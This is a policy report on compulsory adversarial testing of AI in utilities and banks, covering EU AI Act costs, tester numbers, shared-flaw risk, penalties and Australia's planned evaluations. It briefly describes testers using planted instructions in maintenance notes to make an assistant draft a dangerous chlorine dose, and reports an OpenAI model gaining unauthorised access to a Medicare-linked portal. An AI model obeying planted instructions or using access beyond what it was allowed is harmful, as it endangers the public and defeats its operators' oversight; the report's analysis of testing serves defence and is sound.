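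A voluntary safety label might help buyers, and the European Commission considered one in its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act. The Commission expected companies to apply only if the label was worth more to them than it cost. It assumed that most makers of industrial AI would not apply, because the label would appeal to companies whose products depend on users' trust or process personal data. A voluntary scheme could therefore miss most of the AI in control rooms.

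Voluntary arrangements are also easy to leave. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar et al., 2026) notes that voluntary guidance can be more detailed than a law and still carry no penalty for ignoring it. An operator that dislikes a tester's draft report can decline to renew the contract. In 2024 a House of Lords committee called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. Governments can weaken compulsory tests too, as the Fed did when it dropped its qualitative objection to banks' capital plans, but they usually have to do so in public.

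### One flaw in many places

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. The incident shows how one supplier's mistake can disrupt many critical services at once, although the update was neither AI nor an attack.

AI supply is also concentrated. In the Bank of England and FCA's 2024 survey, three companies received 44% of financial firms' mentions of outside model suppliers, and three received 73% of their mentions of cloud suppliers. Because these are shares of mentions, they do not show how many critical systems would fail together. There are no comparable figures for power and water.

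Using different models only partly reduces the danger. Many attacks from the 2025 red-teaming competition also worked on other models, although no recorded session in the simulated nuclear control room defeated all four models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. That study measured ordinary mistakes rather than responses to attacks.

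Suppose 40 utilities each face a 1% yearly chance that an attack disables their AI. If the risks are independent, ten failures in the same year are extremely unlikely. If all 40 use the same product with the same flaw, there could be a 1% chance that they all fail together. The average is 0.4 failures a year in both cases, but when every utility fails at once, none can borrow staff from a neighbour.

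A shared flaw also strengthens the case for making tests compulsory. If a €200,000 test would save each of the 40 utilities €20,000, it would save the group €800,000, but no single utility would buy it. They could agree to split the bill, but each would prefer to let the others pay. A compulsory levy solves this by making them all contribute.

Compulsory testing could also make market concentration worse. A €150,000 test would cost a small vendor almost as much as the average small or medium-sized EU company adds in value in a year (€174,000, according to the Commission's assessment). If such vendors left the market, more operators would depend on the few that remained. Funding the tests through a levy on operators would reduce this risk.

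### What the tests would cost

The Commission's assessment estimated the cost of the AI Act's duties for an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop:

| Item | Estimate | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the rules on data, records and information | €6,000–7,000 per system | Developer |
| Ensuring accuracy and robustness, if the developer does not already do so | €10,733 per system | Developer |
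| A notified body's review of the documents, where required | €3,000–7,500 per system | Developer |
| A notified body's first audit of quality controls, where required | €1,000–2,000 per day | Developer |
| Human oversight | €5,000–8,000 a year | Operator |

These figures come from the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's assessments, first gave the assessment a negative opinion but later approved a revised version.

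Critics thought the estimates were far too low. ITIF, a Washington think tank, warned in *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) that the Act's requirements would be expensive. Its affiliate, the Center for Data Innovation, predicted that they would add 17% to all AI spending and cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS (2021), the research institute behind the Commission's cost study, called that calculation "factually incorrect".

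The 17% seems to come from adding every cost in the study, about €29,000, and dividing by €170,000. That total includes human oversight, which operators pay for, and robustness work that competent developers already do. The Commission also expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk, so applying 17% to all AI spending greatly exaggerates the overall cost. The critics had a better point about quality management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to control its work. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that the study's author, Ben Mueller, counted the hundreds of thousands of euros it can cost to set one up. Commission staff left this out because they believed most AI companies already had one, though a start-up might not.

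None of these estimates covers testing a system against a determined attack. A notified body's document review takes 1 to 2.5 days. The closest comparisons in the Commission's assessment are basic security certifications for digital products, which cost €25,000 to €35,000 in France and about €40,000 in the Netherlands.

SureCloud's *DORA threat led penetration testing* puts the cost of a threat-led penetration test at £200,000 or more, compared with £10,000 to £50,000 for most ordinary penetration tests. Another guide, *RTS on TLPT*, suggests budgeting €150,000 to €400,000 and allowing nine to twelve months. These are vendors' estimates rather than audited costs, and testing one AI system on a test bed could be cheaper.

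Small operators would find the tests much harder to afford than large ones. A €400,000 test every three years would cost a utility with a million households about 13 cents per household a year. For a utility with 5,000 households, even a €150,000 test on the same schedule would cost €10 per household a year. Small operators would need a shared test, a subsidy or an exemption.

### How many testers a rule would need

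Suppose a rule covered 1,000 AI systems and required five testers to spend twelve weeks testing each one every three years. The twelve-week and three-year periods come from the EU's rules for banks, which the guide *DORA TLPT* summarises.

1,000 ÷ 3 × 5 × 12 = 20,000 tester-weeks a year

20,000 ÷ 46 working weeks ≈ 435 full-time testers

At €150,000 to €400,000 per test, the programme would cost €50 million to €133 million a year. If each team also spent four weeks writing its report, the rule would need about 580 testers. Retests after repairs would add more.

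Sharing tests could save far more than that. Suppose the 1,000 systems used only 50 different products. Full teams could test each product every three years, and two people could spend two weeks checking the connections and permissions at each site. That would take about 51 testers. Products change quickly, so testing each one every year would be safer, but it would raise the total to about 94. This works only if vendors cooperate and the sites use the products in similar ways.

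Requiring tests of all 1,000 systems at once would therefore probably lead to rushed tests by inexperienced teams. Starting with the most critical sites would give testers time to train others. The EU postponed its high-risk AI rules partly because assessment bodies were not ready, a problem the Commission had raised in its 2025 proposal (published by the Council of the European Union).

### False assurance, checklists, delay and overlapping rules

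A bad compulsory test could be worse than none if it made people less careful, as Ireland's banks and Dexia showed. Publishing what the tests did not cover helps with this. An operator might also use a good result in court to argue that it had taken reasonable care, but the law could state that a good result is not a defence against negligence.

Operators may also prepare for the test instead of for attackers. Volkswagen knew the conditions of the compulsory laboratory test for diesel cars in advance, and installed software that recognised the test and turned the emission controls up fully only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose the fraud by measuring exhaust on real journeys, and the EU later added road tests. To make similar cheating harder, AI testers should vary their attacks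 and keep some secret, even though this makes results harder to compare.

Delay is a more serious objection when the AI does something useful. If a fraud model would save a bank's customers €1 million a month, a nine-month wait for a test would cost them €9 million. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment postponed the problem without solving it. But a regular test need not happen before launch. European banks undergo threat-led tests on systems they already use. A utility could likewise introduce its assistant with no power to change anything, and let it draft chemical doses only after the test.

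Many companies also complain about overlapping rules. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports 512 responses to a consultation on simplifying EU digital law. A large majority said the rules had become too complex, though companies and business associations sent 63% of the responses. The Commission estimated that its proposed changes, including a single channel for incident reports, could save businesses up to €1.3 billion a year in administrative costs.

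A separate AI test for banks would add to this overlap. Financial firms must already test all systems that support critical functions at least once a year, according to *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial supervisor, the FMA. Supervisors could add AI targets to those tests and accept one another's results. But leaving everything to sector rules would also be risky because, as the Commission warned in 2021, separate laws might define AI inconsistently and give authorities no common way to cooperate. A shared method with sector-specific targets would largely avoid both problems.

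### What should follow a failure

The consequences of a bad result should depend on the harm the testers demonstrated and on who can prevent it:

| Consequence | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repair deadline | The operator or vendor can fix the flaw, and the harm is limited meanwhile | They may block only the attack that testers used |
| Less authority for the AI | It can take or propose dangerous actions | Staff may still trust its advice too much |
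| Manual fallback | Staff cannot rely on its alarms or forecasts | They may be out of practice |
| Suspension | Serious harm is likely and partial limits do not work | The service loses the AI's benefits |

A bank that does badly in a stress test can raise capital, but a utility cannot make its AI assistant resist planted instructions by spending more, because only the developer can retrain the model. Fining the utility for the flaw itself would punish it for something it cannot repair and leave it less money for staff. The supervisor should instead hold the utility responsible for what it controls, such as the AI's permissions, the utility's separate alarms and its ability to work without the AI. Fines make more sense for a utility that ignores a restriction or hides a finding.

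Suppose testers get the assistant to draft a dangerous chlorine dose. The supervisor could order the utility to switch off dose drafting that day, give the vendor 30 days to change how the product handles maintenance notes, and require the product to pass a retest before drafting resumes. If the developer refused to improve the model and no other safeguard worked, drafting would stay off. The utility would lose a convenience but could keep supplying water. The vendor would be obliged to meet the deadline only if the law or its contract with the utility required it.

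A flaw in a widely used product makes suspension harder. If 40 utilities had to switch off the same assistant and each needed six extra people to cover shifts, they would need 240 trained staff at once. The supervisor might have to remove the AI's most dangerous powers at every utility first, then suspend it in stages.

### Other ways to get safer systems

Making operators liable for the harm they cause would give them a reason to test without telling them how. Anderson described how this worked for cash machines. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong. British banks could usually leave the customer with the loss, so they became careless and suffered more fraud.

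However, courts are often reluctant to make infrastructure operators pay for all the harm their failures cause. During the 1977 New York blackout, 77-year-old Julius Strauss fell on the dark basement stairs of his apartment building. A court found the power company, Con Edison, grossly negligent in causing the blackout, but in 1985 New York's highest court ruled that Strauss could not sue the company because his landlord was the customer for the electricity on the stairs. The judges feared that allowing such suits would expose Con Edison to almost unlimited claims.

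A revised EU directive, which national laws must apply from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI. It covers injury, damage to private property and lost personal data, but not the production a factory loses when its water supply fails. Liability is therefore a useful addition to testing, but it leaves out much of the cost of an outage.

Insurers could encourage testing by charging less for tested systems or refusing to cover untested ones. This would be difficult because one flaw can produce thousands of claims on the same day. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that cyber insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it. Since 2023, the Lloyd's insurance market has also required standalone cyber policies to exclude the most severe state-backed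 attacks, which are among the main threats to infrastructure.

Incident reporting costs less than testing, but somebody has to notice the incident and disclose it. In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The public did not learn of it until September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet found OpenAI's initial disclosure inadequate in both timing and method. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, has since told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support compulsory reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Incident reports could help supervisors choose what to test first, but an untested system may have had no incidents only because nobody has attacked it yet.

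A narrower rule would make tests compulsory only above a set level of risk or size. The EU already does this for financial firms, as the Dutch central bank (DNB) explains in *Threat Led Penetration Testing (TLPT)*. A similar rule for AI would save money and scarce testers. But if it were based only on each operator's size, it could miss a product that 500 small utilities use. The rule should therefore also consider how many people depend on the product across all its customers.

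The testing duty could fall on AI developers only. There are far fewer leading developers than infrastructure operators, so a supervisor would need fewer testers. It would also deal directly with the company that can retrain the model, and a repair to the model can help everyone who uses it. But such tests would miss faults in the way an operator connects the model to its plant.

### Australia's compulsory evaluations

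Australia has chosen to begin with developers, after abandoning a broader plan. In 2024 it proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including third-party assessments, that would have covered organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. Region (2025) reported that the government stopped work on the guardrails in December 2025 after objections from business. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, part of the national plan that replaced the guardrails, left existing regulators responsible for AI in their own sectors. A new AI Safety Institute would test AI and advise those regulators.

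The government returned to regulation in July 2026. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, promised Australian standards for AI. News of the Medicare incident followed. In October a parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies and giving security agencies early access to models trained in Australia.

On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that all frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly. A new regulator could impose significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

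The government's own review is more cautious than Albanese's announcement. On reporting, it recommends only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches. The duty to allow independent evaluation comes from the announcement.

Parliament has not yet made any of this law. In August, Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) said legislation for the standards was likely in early 2027. The parliamentary committee's final report, published in November, also backed an AI safety regulator, but Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* points out that the committee's recommendations have no legal force.

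The announced duty would make evaluations compulsory and independent. The government has not said whether evaluators would have to attack the models or whether the public would see the results. Operators would have no new duty to test the systems they build on those models.

Australia also has limited power over developers based abroad. The review recommends encouraging them to set up research and safety work in the country, partly to increase the government's leverage. A foreign developer could respond to strict rules by withdrawing its model from Australia, but a water company cannot move its operations abroad. Australia could therefore enforce a duty on operators more easily, although operators would still need the developers' help to fix the models.
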